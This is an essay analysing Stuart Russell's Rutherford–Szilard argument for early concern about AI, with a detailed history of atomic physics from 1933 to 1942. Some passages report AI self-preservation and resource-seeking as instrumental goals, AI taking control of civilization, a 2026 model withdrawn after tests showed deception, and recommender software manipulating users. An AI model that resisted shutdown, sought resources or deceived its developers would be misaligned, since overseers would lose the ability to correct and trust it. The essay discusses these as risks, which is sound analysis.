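# The Rutherford–Szilard argument: whether unforeseeable breakthroughs justify concern about AI now

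## Russell's argument and what it claims

The Rutherford–Szilard argument is a reply to people who think dangerous AI is too remote to worry about. The argument is that when experts can see no route to a technology, this is weak evidence that nobody will find one soon, so the technology's dangers deserve attention now. It is named after the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who discovered the proton, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next morning at his London hotel. He went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off at least one more. This is the usual account, but records from the period complicate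 it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has used the story to argue against skeptics about AI for more than a decade. He has taught at Berkeley for 40 years (Bomke, 2026, *It's time to get rid of the CEO*), and more than 1,500 universities use the textbook he co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section on what would follow if AI research succeeded, but reached no firm conclusion. Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, that by 2013 he had come to think this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He worries about superhuman AI, meaning AI that makes better decisions than people across most domains that matter.

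"Current methods" means the dominant way of building AI at a given date. In 2026 that is large neural networks (webs of simple computing elements with adjustable connections), which companies train on data and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Paradigm skepticism is the view that current methods will not reach superhuman AI, however far anyone scales them up. A paradigm skeptic can still think that superhuman AI could come from a breakthrough, meaning a new idea that makes possible what existing methods could not do. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible loss. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if people do build superhuman AI by a given method. Someone who puts a method's conditional risk at 20 percent, but gives the method only a 10 percent chance of producing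 superhuman AI, has a catastrophe estimate of 2 percent from that method.

### The story in 2014 and 2019

In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI* that fears of machines taking over belong to a mythology, structured much like a religion, that distracts from real problems. The piece appeared on Edge, a website for conversations among scientists, and Edge's editor invited replies. Russell replied, as did Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who suggested that human-level AI might be centuries away.

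Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", opens with an experiment on uranium fission that Szilard ran on 3 March 1939. Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which releases energy. The experiment showed that it also releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Szilard switched off the equipment and went home with little doubt, he later wrote, that the world "was headed for grief". Russell then turns to the two days in September 1933, relying on the historian Richard Rhodes for the date. He concludes from them that somebody sometimes sees how to do a thing within hours of an authority declaring it impossible, whereas Brooks had spoken of centuries.

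Russell wrote that the story does not prove that AI will end the world, and he said the same of gray goo (a hypothetical swarm of self-copying nanomachines) and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). In his view nobody needed a proof, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". What happened in 1933 supports worry about gray goo as much as worry about AI, so any case for worrying about AI in particular needs other reasons. Russell evidently thought so too, since most of his reply explains why a highly capable machine would be dangerous. He also granted that many arguments for alarm were bad, such as blunt extrapolations from Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and tales of machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil.

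One of Lanier's points fits Russell's case better than Brooks's. Lanier argued that accelerating progress gives no reason to expect advanced AI soon when nobody knows how much work remains. That seems right, but the same uncertainty also leaves no basis for saying that advanced AI is centuries away.

The version in *Human Compatible* is longer and bolder. Russell writes that the release of nuclear energy went from "impossible to essentially solved" within a single day. He adds that Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year and that the first patent for a nuclear weapon was issued in France in 1939. "Essentially solved" is generous, since in 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one. Russell also states his conclusion more strongly, writing that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future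 is at stake".

In the book, Russell criticizes what he calls a kind of denialism among AI researchers who pursue human-level AI while denying that they will reach it. He compares them to a bus driver who, with all of humanity aboard, admits he is driving toward a cliff as hard as he can but promises that the fuel will run out first. Yet in the next paragraph he calls success in AI uncertain, and "quite unlikely" within the next few years, and argues that preparing for it is prudent. The same chapter gives one example from AI itself. Some experts had thought that no program would beat the best human players of the board game Go before 2097, if ever, but AlphaGo did so in 2016 and 2017.

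Russell tells the story most briefly in an undated getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. Asked which breakthroughs human-level AI still required, he agreed that several were missing, then added that they "can happen overnight" and gave the two dates. Here he says Rutherford categorically declared the extraction of atomic energy impossible, a stronger claim than the words he quotes from Rutherford in the book. A stronger denial makes the story more persuasive, so Rutherford's exact words and meaning are worth checking.

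### The argument in steps

Russell tells the story and draws the moral without listing premises. Getting from London in 1933 to a conclusion about AI today takes roughly these:

1. Superhuman AI is possible, and many able and well-funded people are trying to build it.
2. Current methods may lack one or more of the ideas it requires.
3. When a technology waits on a missing idea, the experts' inability to see that idea is weak evidence about when somebody will have it.
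4. Superhuman AI, if people build it on the same principles as AI so far, would probably escape human control, with catastrophic results.
5. Learning to build it safely will take a long time, possibly longer than the interval between the missing idea and the finished machine.
6. Safety work that begins before anyone has the missing idea can still be useful, at a cost worth paying.

Conclusion: people should work on the danger now.

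Russell's argument is interesting because its second premise is a concession to the paradigm skeptic, which lets him make his case without winning the dispute over current methods. The events of 1933 are directly relevant only to the third premise, so he needs other support for the rest.

People who cite the story tend to run together three conclusions of very different strength:

- (a) Expert denial does not prove impossibility.
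- (b) Nobody can rule out an early arrival.
- (c) Work on the danger should start now.

One good counterexample is enough to establish (a), and Szilard's walk provides one if Rutherford did mean that atomic power was impossible. But few skeptics need to deny (a). Brooks's claim was about how far off human-level AI is, and a person can think it is centuries away without claiming to have proved that it will never come.

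The claim that AI could arrive early is about probability, and one story is much weaker evidence for a claim of that kind. People remember Rutherford's remark because events overtook it so quickly. For every such case there may be a dozen forgotten ones in which an authority dismissed a technology and was right. Judging what expert dismissal is worth would require the base rate, meaning the share of all such dismissals that proved wrong. "Cannot rule out" also covers anything from one chance in a million to one in three, and the right response depends heavily on where AI falls in that range. The 2014 wording, "more-than-infinitesimal", commits Russell only to the bottom of the range, while the image of the bus heading for the cliff suggests a probability much nearer the top.

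The practical conclusion (c) requires the last three premises, on danger, lead time and the usefulness of early work. It also has support that does not depend on AI arriving early. In a 2013 talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, which he recounts in *Human Compatible*, Russell asked his audience to imagine a message from a superior alien civilization announcing that it would land in thirty to fifty years. Nobody would put off preparing. He has made a similar point with an asteroid. If preparation takes decades, a forecast of forty years is already a reason to begin, and a skeptic who offers that forecast has conceded the practical conclusion.

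The Rutherford–Szilard story therefore plays a smaller part in Russell's argument than its prominence suggests. It answers people who, like Brooks, put superhuman AI so far away that even slow preparation could wait, and people who expect to see it coming in time. Russell has a further argument against the second group. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview chapter, he told Martin Ford that once a machine can read at better than kindergarten level, it will "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done", because it can then read everything people have written. If he is right, a machine that is obviously limited would soon be followed by one that knows more than anybody, and safety research that began only when the first appeared would come too late for the second. But this is a conjecture about how machines would learn, and nothing in the history of physics supports it.

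### Where the danger comes from

Rutherford and his colleagues had long known that atomic nuclei store immense amounts of energy, and they disagreed with Szilard only over whether anyone could release it. Once a chain reaction looked possible, the prospect of a bomb followed with little further argument. If Szilard had instead thought of a cheap way to desalinate seawater the day after an eminent chemist dismissed the idea, the episode would be equally good evidence that breakthroughs are hard to predict, but it would give no reason to expect a catastrophe. People dispute both whether superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous, and someone could accept everything Russell writes about 1933 and still expect such machines to be harmless. Lanier came close to this position. He held that harm comes from the actuator, the drone or other device that acts on the physical world, and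 that it makes little difference whether a program or a gang of teenagers directs it.

Russell bases his separate premise on misspecified objectives. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that AI research has counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and that people supply those objectives. Human values are very hard to write down completely, so the objective will usually leave something out. The 2014 reply describes the result mathematically. Suppose the state of the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. A system that optimizes the objective will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because it will sacrifice any amount of them for a small gain in the *k* that count. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the solution may be terrible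 for them even though the machine has done exactly what they asked, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Greater capability makes the result worse, since a better optimizer gets closer to the extremes. Almost any objective also gives a capable system reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since it can achieve little otherwise. Russell's everyday example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers set it to maximize clicks, and it learned to do so by changing its users as well as by serving their tastes. For an actuator, he observed in 2014, a system connected to the Internet has billions of screens and most of our infrastructure within reach.

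This premise suits the Rutherford–Szilard argument because it does not depend on neural networks. If the next breakthrough yields a quite different kind of machine, the worry still applies, provided that people give the machine a fixed objective. But there is some tension in the argument, because its audience has to accept that nobody can foresee the idea that will produce superhuman AI, and also be fairly sure of one feature of the resulting machine. Russell can answer that this feature is part of the field's definition of intelligence, so any method that counts as a success will share it. That answer is reasonable, but his own work shows that the definition is optional. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, his essay on the same theme, proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have reason to ask,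 and to let people correct it. The danger he describes therefore applies to one way of building superhuman AI. He thinks early work could help partly because researchers could change the design before anyone supplies the missing idea.

### A skeptic who is still alarmed

Russell needs this argument more than most people who warn about AI, because he is a paradigm skeptic, someone who doubts that larger versions of today's models will become superhuman. People who expect scaling to be enough don't need Szilard's example of an unforeseen breakthrough, because they think the route is already known. In 2019 Russell wrote that several breakthroughs would be needed before AI became superhuman, and his opinion has if anything grown firmer. In a December 2025 press profile, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he doubted that chatbots would lead to artificial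 general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) and suggested that they may have reached "pretty much the plateau".

He gave his reasons in a podcast interview two months later. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he called the field "stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished". He argued that since 2012 researchers have almost exclusively trained circuits, adjusting the strength of connections in a network, whereas programs are "massively more expressive". For example, a short program for long multiplication can handle numbers of any length because it can loop, while a fixed circuit has to grow as the numbers do. Russell sees how much data current systems need as a symptom, since a machine may need four or five billion examples to learn something a person learns from four or five. He was also unimpressed by the later move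 to scale up reasoning models, which spend more computation on exploring possible lines of thought. How much the distinction limits current methods is debatable, since a network that can write and run programs is no longer confined to what its circuit does in a single pass.

None of this has made him calmer. The December profile lists him among about 800 signatories of an October 2025 letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it could be done safely. In a January interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he wanted developers to prove their systems safe, but admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. In February, within days of the podcast, he told a reporter in New Delhi that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to NDTV's *AI arms race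 is Russian roulette with humanity, warns top researcher*, the risk he had in mind was that AI systems would take control, with human civilization as "collateral damage".

Russell uses the Rutherford–Szilard argument to explain how he can see a plateau in current AI methods and still compare AI development to Russian roulette. If the missing ideas could come at any time, doubts about current methods offer little reassurance, and the risk if they are replaced may be as high as ever.

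In the same podcast, Russell also put planned investment in AI at around $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028, some 50 times the scale of the Manhattan Project, and predicted that the bubble would burst unless major breakthroughs arrived, which nobody can schedule. His warning to investors that a breakthrough may not come in time is consistent with his warning to the public that one may come sooner than anyone thinks, because both follow from a wide spread of possible dates. But a wide spread leaves as much room for late dates as for early ones, and it gives no reason to move one's best guess earlier.

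His description of the industry is also in tension with the first premise. Russell complains that nearly all the money now going into AI goes to a single strategy, which he likens to seeing a steam generator the size of a living room and deciding to build the same thing bigger and bigger until it is a power station. An early discovery is more likely when more people are looking for the missing idea, so the sums spent on AI look like a strong reason to expect one. But if he is right, far fewer people are looking for something different than those sums suggest.

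By the autumn of 2026, Russell was also commenting on dangers that required no new idea. OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. That headline is darker than his 2014 reply, which found "cause for optimism" provided that researchers treated the problem as an intrinsic part of their work. A deceptive model that falls short of superhuman AI is not a catastrophe, but it is evidence about whether developers can control what they build, and this evidence comes from current methods, without a new breakthrough like Szilard's.

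## What the records of 1933 to 1942 show

Russell's version of the story depends on the claims that Rutherford ruled out atomic power and that Szilard found the way to it in under 24 hours. Records from the period only partly support the first claim and barely support the second. But they support Russell's argument better than the legend does, because they show that Rutherford was right about the only method physicists had in 1933, and that atomic power came anyway, through a discovery even Szilard did not expect.

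### Rutherford's words

Rutherford's remark survives in several versions. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) quotes the fullest, from *The Times* of 12 September 1933. Rutherford granted that a reaction in "these processes" could release far more energy than the proton that caused it carried, but he expected no overall gain once the protons that caused no reaction were counted. He called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who hoped for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was talking moonshine.

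Other reports repeated Rutherford's word "moonshine" but left out his reasoning. *Nature* reported on 16 September that "such expectations are the merest moonshine", a line quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. A press cable to Rutherford's native New Zealand, printed in the Otago Daily Times as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), was less accurate. It reported that scientists could split the atom into at least 80 constituents, but that experiments had proved the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of Nature" to be moonshine. The figure is probably a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements that earlier chemists had identified.

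Historians also give both a milder and a harsher version of Rutherford's statement. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) have him dismissing only the idea that anyone could exploit atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* also has him stressing this qualification. But his former colleague A. S. Eve wrote in a 1939 biography that Rutherford told the Leicester meeting that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

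The difference matters because the milder remark is about the tools of 1933, while the harsher one is a forecast. Even the wording in Eve's version is only "not likely", so the categorical denial that Russell described to getAbstract is stronger than any of these versions. *The Times* seems the best guide to Rutherford's argument because its report appeared the next morning and includes his reason.

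### The energy balance

Rutherford's phrase "these processes" referred to bombarding light atoms with protons. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton struck a lithium nucleus, the two turned into a pair of helium nuclei (alpha particles), which flew apart with about 17 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. A proton gains one electron volt when it crosses a gap of one volt, so a proton from a one-million-volt machine carries 1 MeV. A successful hit therefore releases about seventeen times the energy the proton carried, which helps explain why newspapers were writing about the end of manual labor.

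The process used more energy than it released because nearly all the protons missed. In a lecture in January 1936, according to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford estimated that one proton in a hundred million hit. At 1 MeV each, that many protons would require 100 million MeV, and the single hit would release 17 MeV, so the machine would consume about six million times as much energy as the reactions released. Lower voltages would reduce the energy used per proton, but they would also make hits rarer, because a nucleus repels a slow proton more effectively. To break even at 1 MeV, roughly one proton in seventeen would have had to hit.

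Ernest Lawrence, who was building larger accelerators at Berkeley, told the press that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that his group would keep improving its aim. This was a reasonable program for physics, but the shortfall was too large to make it a good route to power, and better accelerators never did make lithium a source of electricity. According to Europhysics News (2011), Rutherford's statement was true of a single reaction, and it took a chain reaction to change the prospects for power. Rutherford was in effect a paradigm skeptic about proton bombardment, and he was correct that it would not be a source of power.

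Other scientists were divided over Rutherford's view. The Associated Press found three American scientists, including the physicist Isidor Rabi, who agreed with him about the technical limits. But H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, refused to believe that the discovery of new principles had come to an end. The disagreement continued in the following years. According to a Pittsburgh headline, Albert Einstein called efforts to release atomic energy fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, however, predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. Earlier forecasts had varied just as much. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy was inevitable but might come soon or might take a century, while the biologist J. B. S.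 Haldane expected it some time after people had traveled to the moon. A poll of scientists in 1933 would have shown that many of the most eminent were pessimistic, but also that there was a good deal of disagreement.

### Did Rutherford believe it?

The historian of science John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford hid what he really thought. In a 2011 paper quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew nuclear energy might be harnessed, especially with neutrons, the uncharged particles that his colleague James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. On this view, his public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the arrival of a dreadful new weapon.

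Rutherford had thought about the danger of releasing atomic energy for thirty years. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that the right detonator might set off a wave of disintegration through all matter. In 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defense. Hankey took this for a real intuition, but Badash and colleagues, who report the conversation, are less sure that it was more than idle chatter.

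Other evidence suggests that Rutherford was not concealing his views. He wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he need not be alarmed, because if such a release were feasible it would have "happened long ago on this ancient planet". He added that he slept soundly. He had no obvious reason to mislead Smithells in a private letter, though he may just have been comforting him. The 1936 lecture is awkward for both sides. Rutherford said there that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. So he did see a possible way to release the energy, but he told an audience about it, which would be odd if he was trying to conceal it.

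All of this fits a simpler reading, in which Rutherford thought useful atomic energy unlikely, was not certain, and disliked loose talk about it. His arithmetic gave him an honest reason to be dismissive in 1933, so there is no need to suppose a hidden one. If Jenkin is right, though, the episode is much less useful as an example of an expert failing to see what was coming, and its lesson would instead be about how far the public can rely on what experts choose to say.

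### What Szilard thought of, and when

Szilard told the story of his walk several times, always long afterwards. In an account he dictated around 1960, he was unsure whether the British Association had met in August, September or October. In a 1963 draft, he wrote that he read the newspaper one morning and had the idea the same day. His biographer William Lanouette says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014) that the idea came "after a week or two" of walking around Bloomsbury. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard visited Cambridge between reading the newspaper and having the idea. They write that he first took Rutherford a scheme for a chain of charged particles, and turned to neutrons only after a cold reception. Nobody knows exactly where he crossed the street, according to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*.

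Whether it took a day or a fortnight matters less to the argument than what Szilard had worked out by the end of the walk. He had realized that if some element absorbed one neutron, split and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element that might be or how to look for it.

He did know why it would matter. The year before, in Berlin, he had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel. In it, as Cartwright recounts, a scientist discovers in 1933 how to tap the energy of atoms, and "atomic bombs" follow. Wells took the idea from the published work of Rutherford, the chemist William Ramsay and Rutherford's former collaborator Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 had called the earth a storehouse stuffed with explosives. So people had publicly discussed the danger of atomic energy for three decades before anyone had a plausible mechanism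 for releasing it.

The mechanism depends on a single number. Physicists call it the multiplication factor, *k*, and it is the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes. A chain that begins with 1,000 reactions will have 1,000 × *k*<sup>*n*</sup> of them in the *n*th generation after that. Small differences in *k* have very large effects:

| *k* | Reactions in 10th generation | Reactions in 50th generation |
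|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | about 117,000 |
| 2.0 | about 1 million | about 10<sup>18</sup> |

If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the chain dies out. At exactly one it runs steadily, as in a reactor at constant power, and above one it grows. A physicist who heard the idea from Szilard in January 1939 explains in a recollection on Web of Stories that if the number of neutrons doubles at every step, one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

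The scheme Szilard took to Cambridge shows why Rutherford was unimpressed. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles, which would start the cycle again. But by Rutherford's figure, only one proton in a hundred million splits a lithium nucleus, and each split yields two alpha particles. Even if every alpha particle then produced a new proton, *k* would be two in a hundred million. Szilard later told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

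Neutrons avoid this difficulty because they have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. A neutron released inside a large block of material will usually keep moving until a nucleus absorbs it. Physicists still had to find a nucleus that released more neutrons than it absorbed.

### The 1934 patent

Szilard began filing patent applications in Britain in the spring of 1934. The one on chain reactions became patent 630,726, which he assigned to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The government published it only in 1949. Russell counts it as a patent for a reactor, and it includes a heat exchanger and a turbine, but the process it relied on could not have worked.

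The main example in the specification is a chain with two alternating links. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a double neutron (two neutrons stuck together), becomes carbon-13 and emits a single neutron. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs that neutron, becomes beryllium-8 and emits a double neutron, which goes on to the next carbon nucleus. Each pair of links would release about 3.3 MeV. Because each link absorbs one particle and emits one, *k* could not be more than 1 even if every particle were absorbed by the right nucleus, and any loss would stop the chain. The chain also required double neutrons, which nobody had observed. The final version of the specification, from April 1935, called it essential that two kinds of neutron take part.

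Szilard also listed a reaction that would multiply neutrons, in which a beryllium nucleus absorbs one neutron and releases two. But this reaction uses up about 1.7 MeV of energy. If a neutron arrives with 5 MeV, roughly 3.3 MeV is left for the two outgoing neutrons. If they share it equally, neither has quite enough to repeat the process, so the chain ends after one step. Szilard wrote about what he would do if he had a fuel that gave off both energy and extra neutrons.

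On this evidence, a physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have put it aside. But much can be said in Szilard's defence. Rutherford had speculated in 1920 about neutrons and heavier relatives of them, so double neutrons were a respectable guess. Inventors deliberately draft patents broadly to stop competitors from getting around them. The beryllium mistake was not really Szilard's, because an error in the published mass of helium made it appear that beryllium would release energy when it broke up. In his papers he named uranium among the candidates and described a critical thickness, above which the material would explode. Most of the physicists who dismissed him had never seen the applications and doubted that atomic energy was possible at all, so their dismissal doesn't show that they had spotted the flaws.

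These points show that Szilard was not a crank, but his patent did not solve the problem. He picked uranium because it emits alpha particles, which shows that it is unstable but not that a neutron will make it release more neutrons. In hindsight, it is easy to notice the uranium in his list and overlook the beryllium, the bromine and the double neutrons. Szilard knew what condition a fuel would have to meet, but not whether anything in nature met it.

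### Five years without a fuel

Szilard planned to hire someone to test the 92 known elements one by one. He estimated the cost at £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard carried on with borrowed equipment, and according to Physics Today (1976), he "had not quite reached uranium" when news of fission arrived.

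Enrico Fermi split the uranium nucleus in Rome in 1934 without realizing it. He bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity, which he and most of his colleagues attributed to elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that same year that the nucleus might be breaking into several large fragments, as Cartwright notes, but nobody followed this up. Badash and colleagues write that speculation about splitting heavy elements seems to have been absent before 1939. Noddack's paper shows that this is not quite right, though it does reflect how little influence she had. Szilard trusted the experts on uranium too. If he had tested uranium for extra neutrons, he might well have found them four years early.

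Szilard was also not the only physicist thinking about a chain reaction, as the usual story implies. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau remarked in 1934 that if anyone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since some time between 1932 and 1935. Once Chadwick had found the neutron, several people could evidently think of the idea, though none of them could do much with it.

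Szilard's experiments with indium, his last promising candidate, failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the experiments that would prove him right. Russell could make a stronger case with this episode than with the traffic light story, because it shows that even a committed believer in the chain reaction gave up on it within days of the discovery that made it possible.

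### What fission supplied

The chemists Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify what uranium turned into when bombarded with neutrons. They expected to find radium, which is close to uranium in weight, and used barium, which is chemically similar to radium, to carry it out of solution. When they tried to separate the supposed radium from the barium, the radioactivity stayed with the barium. The product was barium itself, whose nucleus is only a little more than half as heavy as uranium's. They wrote that this conclusion went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and that a run of coincidences might have misled them.

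Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out an explanation. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An absorbed neutron can make it wobble until it stretches into two lobes, which repel each other because both are positively charged, and the neck between them snaps. Meitner and Frisch estimated the energy released at 200 MeV. Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939.

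Fission released about twelve times the 17 MeV from lithium. This was spectacular by the standards of the time, but the energy alone would not have been enough, because the lithium process had fallen short by a factor of millions. Fission was important because a neutron starts it and it produces more neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton to hold together than lighter ones do. Uranium has about 1.6, and ordinary barium has fewer than 1.5. The fragments of a uranium nucleus therefore have more neutrons than they can hold, and some escape. Szilard saw this as soon as he heard the news from Eugene Wigner at Princeton, and he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

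In March and April 1939, groups in New York and Paris measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. One of these experiments was Szilard's with Walter Zinn, which left him expecting grief. *Leo Szilard*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), puts the result at about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. The correct average per fission is about 2.5. For *k* to reach 1, at least 40 percent of those neutrons have to cause another fission, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. In 1933, nobody knew of a reaction for which this calculation could be done.

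Most physicists who had missed fission felt they should have seen it. Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer heard the news from Luis Alvarez and promptly offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from the fragments on a screen. Within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out as well, and soon he was talking about bombs. Oppenheimer is a much better example than Rutherford of a denial that lasted less than a day, although the experiment that changed his mind was one that others had already done.

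### Fermi's 10 percent

Fermi had reached New York weeks before the news of fission. Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from the Germans, and asked Rabi to speak to Fermi about it. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

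People who warn about AI often cite this exchange. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book against building superhuman AI, uses it to argue that even a great expert's first intuition about a drastic change can be a bad guide. But the article skips from the street crossing in 1933 to the conversation with Rabi and Fermi, and has Fermi proposing to share the idea with Germany when Hitler was newly chancellor. The conversation took place in early 1939, when Hitler had been in power for six years. Fermi was estimating what one newly discovered reaction would do, not dismissing a speculative idea about unknown elements, and an experiment settled the question of the neutrons within about two months. He had also thought of the chain reaction independently. The dialogue comes from Szilard, who was recalling it some twenty years later and was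 not a neutral party.

The 10 percent estimate looks too low for the release of neutrons, because the surplus of neutrons in the fragments was a strong reason to expect some to escape. But when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him, Frisch answered that uranium deposits would not exist if one were possible. Rutherford had used much the same reasoning with Smithells. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the survival of the earth is weak evidence about what engineers can do by arranging atoms deliberately. It does show that natural ore will not explode unaided, so there was bound to be some obstacle.

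If Fermi meant a chain reaction that people could actually build, 10 percent is easier to defend. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, records that in the summer of 1940, more than a year after the neutron measurements, it was still far from possible to decide whether anyone could ever obtain a chain reaction. Fermi's actions also suggest that he had not dismissed the matter. In March 1939 he told representatives of the US Navy that both a controlled reaction and an explosive one might be possible, but warned that the data might not yet support accurate predictions.

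By Lanouette's account to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Fermi thought in the summer of 1939 that a chain reaction might be useful in 25 or 50 years. He had one running in less than three and a half years, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Even his shorter figure was about seven times too long for the reactor he went on to build. This was a worse and more telling error than his 10 percent estimate, because he already knew about fission, knew that it released neutrons, and was the world's leading neutron physicist.

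### From fission to a reactor

Most of the work in those years aimed to avoid losing neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Bohr worked out in February 1939 that slow neutrons split the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235, and experiments confirmed this a year later. Fission releases fast neutrons, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows them down without absorbing too many.

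Fermi and Szilard first tried water, and for a time they believed that a mixture of water and uranium would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek showed them that it would not, because water absorbs neutrons, and if they used less of it the uranium-238 would absorb more. Szilard turned to graphite, a form of carbon. Commercial graphite also absorbed too many neutrons, and he and Fermi learned over lunch with the manufacturers that it contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Szilard found purer supplies. German researchers used commercial graphite, concluded that graphite did not work, and spent the war depending on heavy water from a single plant in Norway. Fermi first proposed alternating layers of uranium and graphite, but Szilard persuaded him that lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite in three dimensions would be better. Each of these changes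 raised *k* a little by saving neutrons.

The project moved from Columbia to the University of Chicago in February 1942. After dozens of trial assemblies, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut down the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, just under nine years and three months after the speech in Leicester. Rutherford had died in 1937.

Szilard may have taken only a day in 1933 to state what a solution would look like, but the first reactor came nine years later. More than five of those years passed before fission was discovered. During that time Szilard had his idea, a patent, some savings and great determination, but he got no closer to a reactor. After the discovery, Fermi and eventually the US government worked on the problem, and it took almost four more years to build one.

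Even without the one-day solution, Russell can still draw most of what he needs from the episode. Rutherford's calculation about proton bombardment was sound, but people, probably including Rutherford himself, took it for a judgment about atomic energy in general. It did not apply to a reaction that produced its own neutrons. A sound case against current AI methods would likewise not apply to methods that work differently. But the resemblance would be just as close if fission had been discovered in 1988, or if no element had released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The events of 1933 to 1942 show that a working machine can follow a sound objection by as little as nine years, but they don't show how often this happens.

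## How often other technologies arrived against expert expectation

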